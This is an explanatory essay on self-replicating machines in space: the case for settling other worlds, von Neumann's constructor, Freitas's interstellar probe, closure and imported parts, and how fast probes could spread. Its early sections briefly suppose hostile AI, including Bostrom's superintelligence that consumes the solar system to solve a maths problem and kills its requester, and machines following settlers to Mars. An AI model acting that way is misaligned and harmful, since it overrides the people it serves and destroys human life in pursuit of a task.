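# Self-replicating machines in space and the case for escaping Earth

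## Why people want to escape Earth, and why machines might follow

Some advocates of spaceflight want people to settle other worlds so that humanity survives if a catastrophe destroys life on Earth. They compare a second inhabited planet to a backup copy or an insurance policy. Escape in this sense means establishing a population elsewhere, before any catastrophe, that is large and well equipped enough to survive without Earth. It does not require everyone to leave.

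Self-replicating machines complicate this plan. A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself from the materials around it. Engineers have long proposed such machines as a cheap way to explore and settle space, though nobody has sent one there yet. Like settlers, the machines would need to cross space and use what they found on arrival. A machine that could turn asteroid rock into more machines would need no supplies from Earth, and if the copies became dangerous, the distance between planets might not protect anyone.

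### Existential risk, colonies and the singularity

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and intensity, meaning how badly they affect each person. Existential risks are extreme on both measures. Bostrom excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however terrible, and calls them endurable. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a worldwide dark age that eventually passes.

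Bostrom argued that before the middle of the twentieth century, the only significant existential risk was probably a very rare asteroid or comet impact. Human technology has since added others. His rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out puts the deliberate release of self-replicating machines at the top, just above nuclear war, with badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease a little further down. He offered the ranking, now more than twenty years old, as a basis for discussion. He had in mind robots the size of bacteria that would feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat up the living world. A machine able to work with bare rock could also copy itself on the Moon or Mars.

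A self-sustaining colony is one that could live and grow indefinitely without supplies from Earth, and none exists yet. Astronauts have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but cargo ships bring their food and spare parts, and the crew would have to come home if the launches stopped. A town on Mars that still needed medicines or microchips from Earth would hold out longer, but if Earth were lost it would survive only until its stores ran out.

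A technological singularity is a period of very fast change set off by machines that become far more capable than humans. In a benign singularity the most capable machines protect human life and interests. In a hostile singularity they destroy or displace humans, though not necessarily out of malice. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence is asked by its makers to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

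### The backup argument

The case for a second world has four steps:

1. Some catastrophes could kill everyone on a planet, or leave the survivors unable to recover.
2. People on a second, independent world would live through a catastrophe that destroyed only the first.
3. The second world can serve as a backup only if it is already self-sustaining when the catastrophe comes.
4. Humanity should therefore settle a second world while it still can.

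Bostrom stressed that people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, as they usually do with dangers, because an error leaves no opportunity to learn from it. The demand to act early follows from this.

The backup argument depends mostly on the second world being independent of Earth. A colony can supply itself and still be destroyed by the same event as Earth. The risk that one event could destroy several worlds is called a common-cause risk, and a second world gives little protection against it. Similarly, a second emergency generator gives little protection against a flood if both generators are in the same basement. The strength of the backup argument therefore depends on how much of the existential risk comes from events that would spare the second world.

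Bostrom's list contains one pure case of a common-cause risk. If humans live in a computer simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off, and every colony would end at the same moment, however far it was from Earth. The example shows that settling more worlds reduces a risk only when the risk can destroy one world without destroying the rest.

### From Halle to Musk

Louis Halle, a former US State Department official, published an early version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980, writing that space colonies would keep humanity safe if there were a nuclear war. The physicist Stephen Hawking later brought the idea to a much wider public. In 2001 he told the *Daily Telegraph* that he did not expect the human race to last another thousand years unless it spread into space. His larger long-term worry was biology, particularly a virus that people might create by accident or on purpose.

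In an episode of Religion Lab's *Sacred & Profane*, a University of Virginia podcast, the scholar Mary-Jane Rubenstein calls Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, the most prominent advocate of Mars as a backup planet. Musk has spoken of putting a million people there by 2050. Over the years he has given many reasons, including overpopulation, a comet strike, war and artificial intelligence.

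The emphasis has shifted between these three men, and the shift matters because distance from Earth protects against some dangers better than others. A nuclear war on Earth would stay there unless somebody carried it further. A virus can cross space only inside a passenger or cargo, while a sufficiently capable machine might be able to cross on its own. The backup argument began with nuclear war, and its best-known advocate now applies it to machines, which distance may not stop.

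### Hassabis's objection

In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference, and soon afterwards Hassabis toured SpaceX. According to a *New York Times* history of OpenAI, relayed by Gizmodo, Musk said during the visit that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis, who was looking for investors, replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. The exact wording of both remarks is uncertain because they come from the newspaper's retelling.

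Musk reportedly had no answer. According to Gizmodo, fear of AI was already one of his main reasons for wanting to leave Earth. If so, the new idea for him was that AI could follow people into space. He soon invested in DeepMind. In *DeepMind's boss joins Bill Gates, Werner Herzog, and many others*, Nolan links the investment to his alarm at the conversation and his wish to stay close to the technology. Neither man immediately answered Nolan's request for comment.

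Nolan groups Hassabis with several other critics of the plan, but the others object to its cost, its morality or its chances of success. Bill Gates thought the money would do more good paying for vaccines. The film director Werner Herzog called the plan an obscenity and wanted people to keep Earth habitable instead. Four scientists found technical, scientific and ethical flaws in it and considered a colony on the Moon more realistic. Hassabis granted that the colony might be built and might thrive, but questioned whether it would be independent of the danger it was meant to escape.

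Bostrom had published an example of the problem ten years before the tour. The calculating device in his story uses up the whole solar system, so it would consume Mars as well as Earth.

The central question is whether people can protect themselves by moving away from a danger that can follow them. Self-replication makes this question harder because an attacker would have to send much less. A hostile power sending an army to Mars would face the same enormous costs as the settlers, who must haul people, food and air across millions of kilometres. If it used self-replicating machines, it would need to deliver only one working copy, or a small batch in case some failed, and the rest could be built on the spot.

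### What Musk proposed in 2026

In July 2026, Musk still said that Mars could shield people from pandemics and rogue AI. Settlers can turn away a ship that may carry an infection, and the infection then has no other way to reach them. Mars could also protect them from an AI that wrecked power grids and supply chains on Earth but could not leave. His claim about AI is much weaker for a system that could design and launch its own spacecraft, which is the kind Hassabis described.

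In December 2026 Musk discussed the survival of knowledge in an interview for *God Coded*, a series from the American magazine *Tablet*. Kommersant's *Маск назвал три угрозы, способные уничтожить цивилизацию* (2026) reports that he named natural disaster, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats that could destroy civilisation, and put the probability above zero. He feared a new dark age like the one after the fall of the western Roman Empire, when people lost engineering skills such as building aqueducts. To guard against this, he suggested keeping copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes physical archives, engraved in stone or a similarly durable material, from which people could learn to rebuild modern technology.

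InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) points out that Musk has not explained how he would store a backup of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars, make it last or let later generations access it. The article also calls his account of Roman history too simple, since crafts and engineering kept developing in parts of Europe and beyond. Access seems the most serious gap, because people who had forgotten how to build rockets could not reach an archive on the Moon. Such an archive would help a colony already nearby, or survivors on Earth who could still pick up a radio signal from it.

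Archives also address a milder class of disaster than colonies do. In Bostrom's terms, a dark age that ends is endurable, and Musk seems to see it similarly. InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports his view that if this civilisation falls, another will rise as long as a core remains. A good library might shorten the wait by centuries, but it would be worthless if a catastrophe left nobody to read it, as a hostile singularity could.

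### Three escape scenarios

People who talk about escaping Earth may have very different distances in mind. The most modest scenario is a refuge inside the solar system, either on the Moon, Mars or an asteroid, or in a free-floating habitat. With present engines, a ship takes a few days to reach the Moon and roughly seven months to reach Mars.

A colony at another star is a far larger undertaking. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, which travels at about 17 kilometres a second, would take some 75,000 years to cover that distance, and no existing spacecraft could take people to another star. The most extreme scenario is flight to distant galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light years away, and the galaxies relevant to this kind of escape are much further away.

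An asteroid is the easiest catastrophe to outlast because it strikes only one planet. A self-sustaining colony on Mars would survive it about as surely as one in Andromeda. But the Sun is slowly growing brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable in around a billion years. Every refuge in the solar system depends on the Sun, so a civilisation that wanted to last much longer would have to leave the solar system.

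Nuclear war on Earth would be fairly easy to survive from far away. The blast, the fallout and any smoke that darkened the sky would remain on Earth. A refuge on Mars would be safe as long as the warring states ignored it, but they might not. Rockets that carry settlers can also carry warheads, and a settlement that belonged to one side could become a target for the other. An attack on a colony at another star would take decades to arrive, even with ships far faster than any that now exist.

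A seven-month voyage to Mars would work as a quarantine for most infections, because infected passengers would fall ill before they landed. Bostrom worried about an engineered virus that combines a long latent period with a high death rate. If the latent period outlasted the voyage, passengers could carry the virus to Mars without feeling ill. A colony could refuse every ship until the danger had passed, but only if it needed nothing from Earth. A journey to another star would last so long that an infection would either die out or kill the crew before arrival.

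Machines need no air or food, could wait through a journey of thousands of years, and might build their own ships. A refuge inside the solar system offers little protection against them, since anything able to launch a spacecraft from Earth can reach it within months or years. A colony at another star gains time, possibly a lot, but machines that can cross the same distance will eventually reach it. Distance might protect people permanently only if they fled to distant galaxies. The universe is expanding, and galaxies that are far enough apart recede from each other so quickly that no pursuer could ever close the gap. The people fleeing would have to leave early enough and travel fast enough to put that much space between themselves and the machines.

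## How a machine could copy itself in space

In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann set out to show that a machine could copy itself. He had already worked out the basic organisation that most computers still use, and he wanted to understand machines far more complex than any of his time. His purely logical scheme specifies which parts a self-copying machine needs and what each part does, but not how to mine and process the materials. Engineers have since produced several designs, but nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

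### Von Neumann's constructor

Many people thought a self-copying machine was impossible in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, lists the usual objections. Some critics held that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Others argued that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. A machine needs a full description of itself to make a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on.

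Von Neumann's machine has four parts, which Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, matches with the machinery of a living cell:

- The constructor takes in material and builds whatever a description specifies, much as a cell's ribosomes build proteins.
- The copier duplicates a description without acting on it, as enzymes duplicate DNA.
- The controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
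- The description specifies the other three parts, and corresponds to the DNA itself.

The machine uses its description twice:

1. The controller passes the description to the constructor, which reads it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine is complete except that it has no description.
2. The controller passes the same description to the copier, which duplicates it symbol by symbol as plain data.
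3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The regress never starts, because the description covers only the constructor, the copier and the controller, and does not have to describe itself. The copier can duplicate the description's symbols without interpreting them, as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. The objection about cars and assembly lines fails too, since the constructor can build anything its description specifies, including a machine as complex as itself. Changing the description would make the constructor build something different.

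Von Neumann first pictured a robot floating in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its instruction tape and, if it is the wrong one, throws it back and tries again. He later wanted a version he could treat mathematically, and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid. Each square on von Neumann's infinite grid is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern that could extend an arm of active squares and build any passive pattern, including a copy of itself.

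The grid version shows that a machine can copy itself in principle, but not that anyone can build one. The earlier version leaves out the difficulty of making parts, because its robot finds them ready-made, while a machine on an asteroid would have to make them from rock. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by putting a fuse into another finished robot.

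### Freitas's interstellar probe

A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating machine that travels between stars and copies itself on arrival. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, worked out the masses and times for one. He started from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed starship with fusion engines. Daedalus would only fly past its target, but Freitas's probe has to stop and build, so it needs much more fuel. Its launch mass is 10.7 million tonnes, all but about 560,000 tonnes of it fuel.

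The ship carries a 443-tonne package of robots and equipment, which Freitas calls the seed. The seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet and grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build and fuel one new ship with a new seed aboard. The replication time, the time a machine takes to copy itself completely, is therefore about a thousand years, not counting the journey.

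Freitas included the factory because the seed alone would need 390,000 years to build a ship. While the seed makes more of its own machinery, its mass doubles roughly every 52 years. If it kept growing for another 500 years before it started on ships, the factory would reach 270 million tonnes and could build three ships every two years.

These numbers depend on some generous assumptions, including a roughly tenfold improvement on the space and manufacturing technology of Freitas's day and engines that still don't exist. He estimated most of the masses by scaling up Daedalus or existing industrial plants. He meant the design to show that such a probe is plausible, and warned readers not to treat it as a blueprint.

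### From rock to working machine

Freitas divided the work among thirteen kinds of robot. Satellites first map the moon for promising ore deposits. Mining robots then dig up 3,860 kilograms of rock every second for 500 years, leaving a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. That is more than 100,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of ship, not counting fuel. About two thirds of the digging is for molybdenum, a metal the ship needs in large amounts but which makes up less than two parts per million of the rock.

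The next step is refining, for which Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has put together a set of chemical processes suited to asteroids and the Moon. Carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at about 55°C to form a gas, leaving the rest of the ore behind. Reversing the reaction gives pure nickel and returns the carbon monoxide for reuse. The same process works for iron and cobalt at higher temperatures and pressures. For metals bound to oxygen, Ellery would use an electric current in molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000°C. The current removes the oxygen and leaves a metal powder that can go into a 3D printer.

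A 3D printer builds objects layer by layer from a computer file, so one printer can make parts of many shapes. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) chose a printer that squeezes out metal powder mixed with an organic binder. Heat then burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The smallest printers of this type weigh less than 20 kilograms, while a printer that melts powder with a laser weighs more than 100. Metallic asteroids could supply the powder, and carbon-rich asteroids could supply the binder.

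Most of the machines in the chain also need motors. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) treats the electric motor as the key to a self-replicating machine for the Moon, since drills, robot arms and printers are all arrangements of motors. By 2022 Ellery's group had 3D-printed a prototype motor, but they had yet to print the coils, which were wound, and people did some of the assembly by hand.

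Electronics are the hardest part to copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, estimates that a machine for making microchips may weigh 35,000 times as much as its product. In 1980, Freitas had calculated that a kilogram of robot makes electronics more than a thousand times as slowly as it makes ordinary parts. By his first calculation, making the factory's computers would take 709 tonnes of machinery, which is more than the mass of the whole seed. His solution was to use a much smaller set of robots and have half of them spend 267 years only copying themselves, after which they and their copies would switch to making computers.

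Ellery wants to replace microchips with vacuum tubes, which computers used before the transistor. A tube needs only a few materials, chiefly tungsten, nickel, glass and an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Tubes are bulky, so he proposes wiring them into analogue neural networks rather than conventional digital circuits. His group had not printed a tube by 2022. If it does, someone will still have to show that a computer built from printed tubes can run a mine and a factory.

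Assembly robots then fit the parts together. Ellery's group has demonstrated a very simple case, in which a printed motor and gears assemble two jointed panels. Freitas's design also includes inspection robots, which check the ore for mineral content, the refined metals for purity and the finished parts for flaws. About 7,700 maintenance robots keep the factory running. The seed carries six copies of its plans, and its computers compare them before use because a mistake could pass to every later seed.

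The whole chain needs power. Freitas's seed takes over the ship's 412-megawatt supply, and the mature factory runs on 5,000 megawatts from fusion reactors, about as much as five large nuclear power stations produce. Borgue and Hein ruled out fusion because they wanted technology that exists or soon will. Asteroids contain too little uranium to be a practical fuel source for a small probe. They therefore chose solar panels, which confine their probe to the solar system because sunlight weakens with distance, from about 1,370 watts per square metre near Earth to 50 near Jupiter.

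### Closure and imported parts

Closure is the share of a self-replicating machine's mass or parts that it can make without imports. Freitas and Merkle also apply the idea to energy and information, so a factory that depends on operators on Earth lacks full closure even if it makes all its own parts. Engineers call the imported items "vitamin parts", by analogy with people, who can reproduce but cannot make vitamin C and must get it from food.

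NASA's 1980 study examined closure for a factory on the Moon. A 100-tonne seed would land there and expand using only lunar materials, with a target of making its own mass in about a year. The team calculated how much lunar soil such a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. The answer depends heavily on how many chemical elements the machinery contains:

| Composition of the machinery | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of machinery at full closure |
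|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average non-fuel materials used by people | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases the factory reaches more than 90% closure after processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The remaining processing is to extract small amounts of rare elements. The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that importing the last 5 to 10% might well be cheaper. Designers can also avoid rare elements altogether. In Ellery's list of materials, nickel is used for wire, mirrors and vacuum tube parts.

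A factory that has the right elements must still be able to turn them into all its own parts. If it cannot make its own ball bearings, engineers can add a machine that does, but the factory may be unable to make some of that machine's parts. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough. Freitas and Merkle offer Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit as a sign of what is possible. The plant took in iron ore, coal and rubber, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. But it produced cars rather than copies of itself, and it had a large human workforce.

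Borgue and Hein accepted partial closure from the start. Their probe has a mass of about 70 kilograms and can make 47 kilograms of a copy, or roughly 70% of its mass. This portion is mostly structures and mechanical parts, including those of the printer and the mining equipment. Computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, optical parts and the wiring inside motors make up the other 23 kilograms and have to come from Earth.

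Imports put a ceiling on growth. If a machine of mass *m* has closure *c*, each copy uses up imports with a mass of (1 − *c*)*m*. A stock of imports of mass *M* therefore supports

*M* / ((1 − *c*)*m*) copies.

For Borgue and Hein's probe, (1 − *c*)*m* is 23 kilograms, so a tonne of imported parts is enough for 43 copies. That limit covers all the probe's descendants, because they draw on the same stock. Their number could double repeatedly, but growth would stop at the forty-third copy, however much asteroid material was left to mine.

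As closure rises, the same stock of imports supports many more copies. At 90% closure, a 1,000-tonne stock is enough for 100 copies of a 100-tonne factory. At 99%, it is enough for 1,000. At full closure, imports no longer limit the number of copies. Below full closure, people on Earth could stop runaway growth by stopping the shipments, but this works less well when the imports are very light. If microchips made up a ten-thousandth of a machine's mass, a stock of chips weighing as much as one machine would be enough for 10,000 copies.

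Engineers may not pursue full closure for cost reasons alone. Borgue and Hein compared the launch costs of their probe with those of ordinary 25-kilogram probes. Their probe becomes cheaper after about 17 copies at 70% closure, 7 at 75% and 4 at 90%. Most of the saving comes from the early increases in closure, and the hardest parts to make tend to be light. Engineers are more likely to seek full closure because of distance, as on a voyage to another star, or because they want to be independent of Earth.

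### From one seed to the asteroid belt

With full closure, the only material limit is the supply of rock. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and a 100-tonne seed has a mass of 10⁵ kilograms. The number of doublings between them is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

log₂(2.4 × 10²¹ / 10⁵) ≈ 54.4.

Fifty-five doublings would therefore be enough to turn the entire belt into machines. The table compares the one-year doubling time that NASA's team aimed for with the 52 years implied by Freitas's growth rate.

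| Doublings | Total mass of machines | Time at 1 year each | Time at 52 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 100,000 tonnes | 10 years | 520 years |
| 20 | about 100 million tonnes | 20 years | 1,040 years |
| 30 | about 100 billion tonnes | 30 years | 1,560 years |
| 50 | about 5% of the belt | 50 years | 2,600 years |
| 55 | more than the whole belt | 55 years | 2,860 years |

For most of this time the belt would look almost untouched. Five doublings before the end, 95% of it would still be rock.

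In practice the machines could not use all the rock. If they needed 45 kilograms of it for each kilogram of machinery, as in NASA's lunar design, the belt would run out after about 49 doublings. Growth would also slow long before that, for reasons the calculation leaves out.

Freitas's factory uses about 14 watts of power per kilogram. Sunlight in the middle of the asteroid belt is about a seventh as strong as it is near Earth. A 100-tonne seed that used the same power per kilogram would need about 38,000 square metres of solar panels there, if the panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity. Each copy has to build panels on this scale before it can work at full speed.

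Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, and in a vacuum a machine can lose heat only by radiating it or by passing it into the ground. At room temperature a surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so Freitas's 5,000-megawatt factory would need around 11 square kilometres of radiators. Hotter radiators could be much smaller, but the machines would still have to spread out as they multiplied. A compact cluster would overheat as it grew, because a cluster with eight times the mass and the same shape has only four times the surface area.

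Transport slows as the machines spread out. The first copies use up the rock around them, so later ones have to haul material in or move away. If only the machines at the edge can expand, and the edge advances across a surface at a steady speed, the total grows with the square of time, which is far slower than repeated doubling. Freitas and Merkle note that NASA's lunar factory was to stay circular as it expanded, to keep the distances inside it short. No layout could keep distances short in the asteroid belt, where sizeable asteroids are typically hundreds of thousands of kilometres apart or more and a cargo flight can take months or years.

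Fifty-five years is thus a lower limit, and real machines would very likely take much longer. Even if their numbers doubled only once every ten years on average, they would consume the belt within six centuries.

### The technology in 2026

As of 2026, no machine can fully copy itself from raw materials. The closest examples each do a small part of the process. RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts, but a person must supply the rest and assemble them. Researchers have also built modular robots that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules, a small-scale version of von Neumann's sea of parts. Ellery's experiments support the conclusion that some of the necessary parts could come from a short list of common materials. He goes further than this evidence when he describes self-replicating probes as imminent, based on a printed motor and a plan for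 printed electronics.

Borgue and Hein judged in 2020 that a partly self-replicating probe could fly within ten years, but that full self-replication was beyond the technology of the time. This was because 3D printing and asteroid mining were immature, and because they thought AI could not manage a large factory or navigate without help from Earth. Their view of AI is now the most dated of these reasons. AI agents now complete long pieces of software work on their own, and controlling the factory looks like a smaller obstacle than it did. Full self-replication would still need hardware that better software alone cannot provide, such as a compact chip plant and a refinery that works in almost no gravity.

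In June 2026 Musk said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would form the first von Neumann probe together with solar panels. The idea behind the remark is reasonable. Freitas and Merkle observe that a country's factories together already make everything needed for more factories, as long as people work in them. If robots could do all of that work, industry could in principle copy itself without people.

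Optimus would replace only the workers. It would still need mines, refineries and machine tools wherever it landed, and its own motors, batteries and chips come from factories on Earth. Solar panels could power it near a star but would be useless between stars. A team of these robots on an asteroid could probably assemble more robots from a shipment of parts. But until they could make chips, or some substitute, from local rock, they could build only as many robots as the shipment had parts for.

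## How fast self-replicating probes could spread

If someone solved the problems of full self-replication and launched a von Neumann probe at a nearby star, how quickly its copies spread would depend on their speed, the distance of each flight, and the time they need to copy themselves before the next one. Estimates of the time the probes would need to cross the Milky Way range from under a million years to 300 million, mostly because they are based on different values for these three quantities.

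### The speed of the front

The stars that the probes have reached form a growing region around their home, and the outer edge of that region is the front. Each probe flies a distance *d* at cruise speed *v*, then stops for the replication time *T* before its copies fly on. The flight takes *d*/*v*, so the front advances by *d* in a total time of *d*/*v* + *T*. Its speed is therefore

*v*_eff = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *T*).

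With distances in light years and times in years, this gives the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, *c*.

If probes travel 10 light years per hop at 0.1*c* and take 500 years to replicate, half the time Freitas's design needs, each cycle lasts 600 years, including 100 years of flight. The front of the expansion therefore moves at 10/600, or about 0.017*c*. At that speed, it would cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years across, in about 6 million years.

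Machines in this example spend five sixths of their time copying themselves, so better engines would help very little. Even if the flights took no time, the front would move at only *d*/*T*, or 0.02*c*. Replication time matters more than cruise speed whenever the stop (*T*) lasts longer than the flight (*d*/*v*).

| Hop (light years) | Cruise speed | Replication time | Front speed | Time to cross the Milky Way |
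|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1*c* | 500 years | 0.017*c* | 6 million years |
| 10 | 0.2*c* | 500 years | 0.018*c* | 5.5 million years |
| 10 | 0.1*c* | 250 years | 0.029*c* | 3.5 million years |
| 10 | 0.1*c* | 1,000 years | 0.009*c* | 11 million years |
| 100 | 0.1*c* | 500 years | 0.067*c* | 1.5 million years |
| 10 | 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 500 years | 0.00006*c* | 1.8 billion years |

Doubling the cruise speed saves half a million years, while halving the replication time saves 2.5 million. Longer hops save even more because the machines stop less often. At Voyager's speed, travel time matters more than replication time, because each hop takes about 176,000 years and a 500-year stop makes almost no difference.

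The number of probes rarely limits how fast they spread. If the population doubled every 600 years, there would be one probe for each of 100 billion stars after 37 doublings, or about 22,000 years. But only the probes at the edge of the expansion can reach new stars, and crossing the galaxy still takes 10,000 successive hops.

### Estimates for the Milky Way

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart estimated how fast settlers could spread through the galaxy by starship. They would first go to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and their colonies would later send out expeditions of their own. At 0.1*c* and without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If the settlers paused between voyages for about as long as each voyage took, the time would roughly double. After a voyage of 20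 light years, they would have 200 years to grow from a landing party into a society that can build starships.

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler considered sending self-replicating machines instead of settlers. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his argument that the senders need to pay for only enough probes for one to copy itself successfully in another solar system. The copies then reach the remaining stars at no further cost to the senders. Tipler estimated that filling the galaxy would take up to 300 million years, longer than Hart's estimate, because he assumed rockets like those of his own day, though with computers of roughly human intelligence. At that pace, the edge of the region reached by the probes would advance at an average of about 100 kilometres a second, six times Voyager's speed.

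In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), the astronomer Keith Wiley estimated that the front would probably move at about 0.05*c*, which gives a crossing time of 2 million years. He assumed that the ships fly at 0.1*c* and stop between flights for a few decades, about as long as a flight to a nearby star and far less than Freitas's thousand years. He also suggested that if a civilisation's people were software, they could travel in the probes, and settlement would be as fast as exploration.

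Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated the spread of probes instead of using a formula. They filled a box with up to 200,000 stars and released a probe that could reach at most 0.00003*c*, or 9 kilometres a second, under its own power. In one version, the probes flew to the nearest unvisited star, stopping and starting again each time. In another, the probes used slingshots, in which a probe swings around a moving star and picks up some of the star's speed without burning fuel.

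A single probe without slingshots needed about 10 billion years to visit all 200,000 stars. Self-replication cut the time to between 5 and 10 million years. Slingshots cut it from 100 million years to about a million. The last 1% of the stars took disproportionately long because the first probe to claim a star kept other probes away, even closer ones. Better coordination could avoid this delay.

Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated that probes would take about 100 million years to spread across the whole galaxy without slingshots and 10 million with them. The first figure must be too low, because a probe travelling at 9 kilometres a second needs 3.3 billion years to cover 100,000 light years, however many copies it makes on the way. They had scaled up the number of stars in a box where stars are several times as crowded as they are near the Sun, which made the distances too short. The slingshot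 figure is more plausible, since repeated boosts took the probes to about 0.01*c*.

However, these probes copy themselves in flight, using material they collect from the thin gas between the stars, which is almost entirely hydrogen and helium. A machine like Freitas's would have to land and dig for its metals, losing the speed it had gained from the slingshots.

### Eternity in six hours

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching probes from a single solar system directly at every reachable galaxy, instead of spreading by short hops. These flights are so long that replication time hardly matters. On a trip to Andromeda at half the speed of light, a 500-year stop to replicate slows the spread by only 0.01 per cent.

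They used what engineers call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows even if nobody can build it yet. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task. The plan then goes as follows:

1. **Design a replicator.** An acorn can weigh a gram and grow into an oak using sunlight, so Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 30 grams for a machine with its own AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's seed.
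2. **Take Mercury apart.** The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. They throw rock into space and turn it into solar collectors, which beam power back so that the machines can dig faster. If each batch takes five years and half the rock is usable, the planet is gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.
3. **Capture the Sun's output.** The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and power stations around the Sun. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power.
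4. **Launch the probes.** Electromagnetic guns or lasers accelerate them with 50% efficiency, so the probes need to carry fuel only for braking.
5. **Repeat on arrival.** Each replicator builds a swarm around a new star and launches probes at the other stars in that galaxy.

A probe's braking rocket determines how fast it can travel, because the probe has to stop when it arrives. Faster probes can reach more galaxies, since the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away.

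| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is the figure for fusion rockets. With 500-tonne replicators, the same swarm would take several hundred to about 11,000 years to collect the energy, depending on the rocket. That is still short compared with flights of millions or billions of years.

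The 31-year estimate for taking Mercury apart looks too short because of the waste heat. Lifting the last half of the planet in four years takes about 4.5 × 10²¹ watts. If the launchers wasted the same amount as heat, and that heat went into the planet, the surface would have to reach around 6,000°C to radiate it away. Keeping the surface below 500°C would stretch the four years to nearly 20,000, unless the machines had enormous radiators. But a swarm made of thin film would need far less of the planet, and a delay of 20,000 years would barely affect the probes' arrival times.

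Armstrong and Sandberg thought their most vulnerable assumptions were those about rocket efficiency and dust. At launch, the fission probe has about a million times the mass of the replicator. If its rocket were half as efficient as they assumed, the launch mass would rise from about 35 tonnes to more than 9,000 tonnes.

Dust is an even greater problem at high speed. At 0.99*c*, a grain with a mass of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

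*R* = exp(*dAρ*),

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies *R* is about 31, which they rounded up to 40 probes per galaxy. Because the relation is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise 31 to about 700 trillion. A probe with ten times the cross-section would face the same odds.

The calculation uses a probe cross-section of one square centimetre for the coasting part of the flight. A 5-kilogram iron rod that thin would be about six metres long, which might be feasible. The calculation seems to use the same cross-section for the 15-tonne fusion probe, but an iron rod of that mass would be 19 kilometres long. The fusion and fission versions therefore need either good shielding, which the calculation leaves out, or many more than two probes sent to each galaxy.

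### Expansion near the speed of light

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the physicist S. Jay Olson modelled expansion in which the front moves at a large fraction of the ships' speed, which he called aggressive expansion. This requires stops that are much shorter than the flights, or no stops at all.

In Olson's main scenario, probes called expanders never slow down. They scoop up gas as they fly and use it as fuel and as raw material for copies. At set intervals they also build a seed probe, which brakes, multiplies and takes over the matter in its region. Olson's *T* is therefore the time between the first probe passing a region and a visible change to the matter there. It does not slow the front, which moves at the expanders' full cruise speed.

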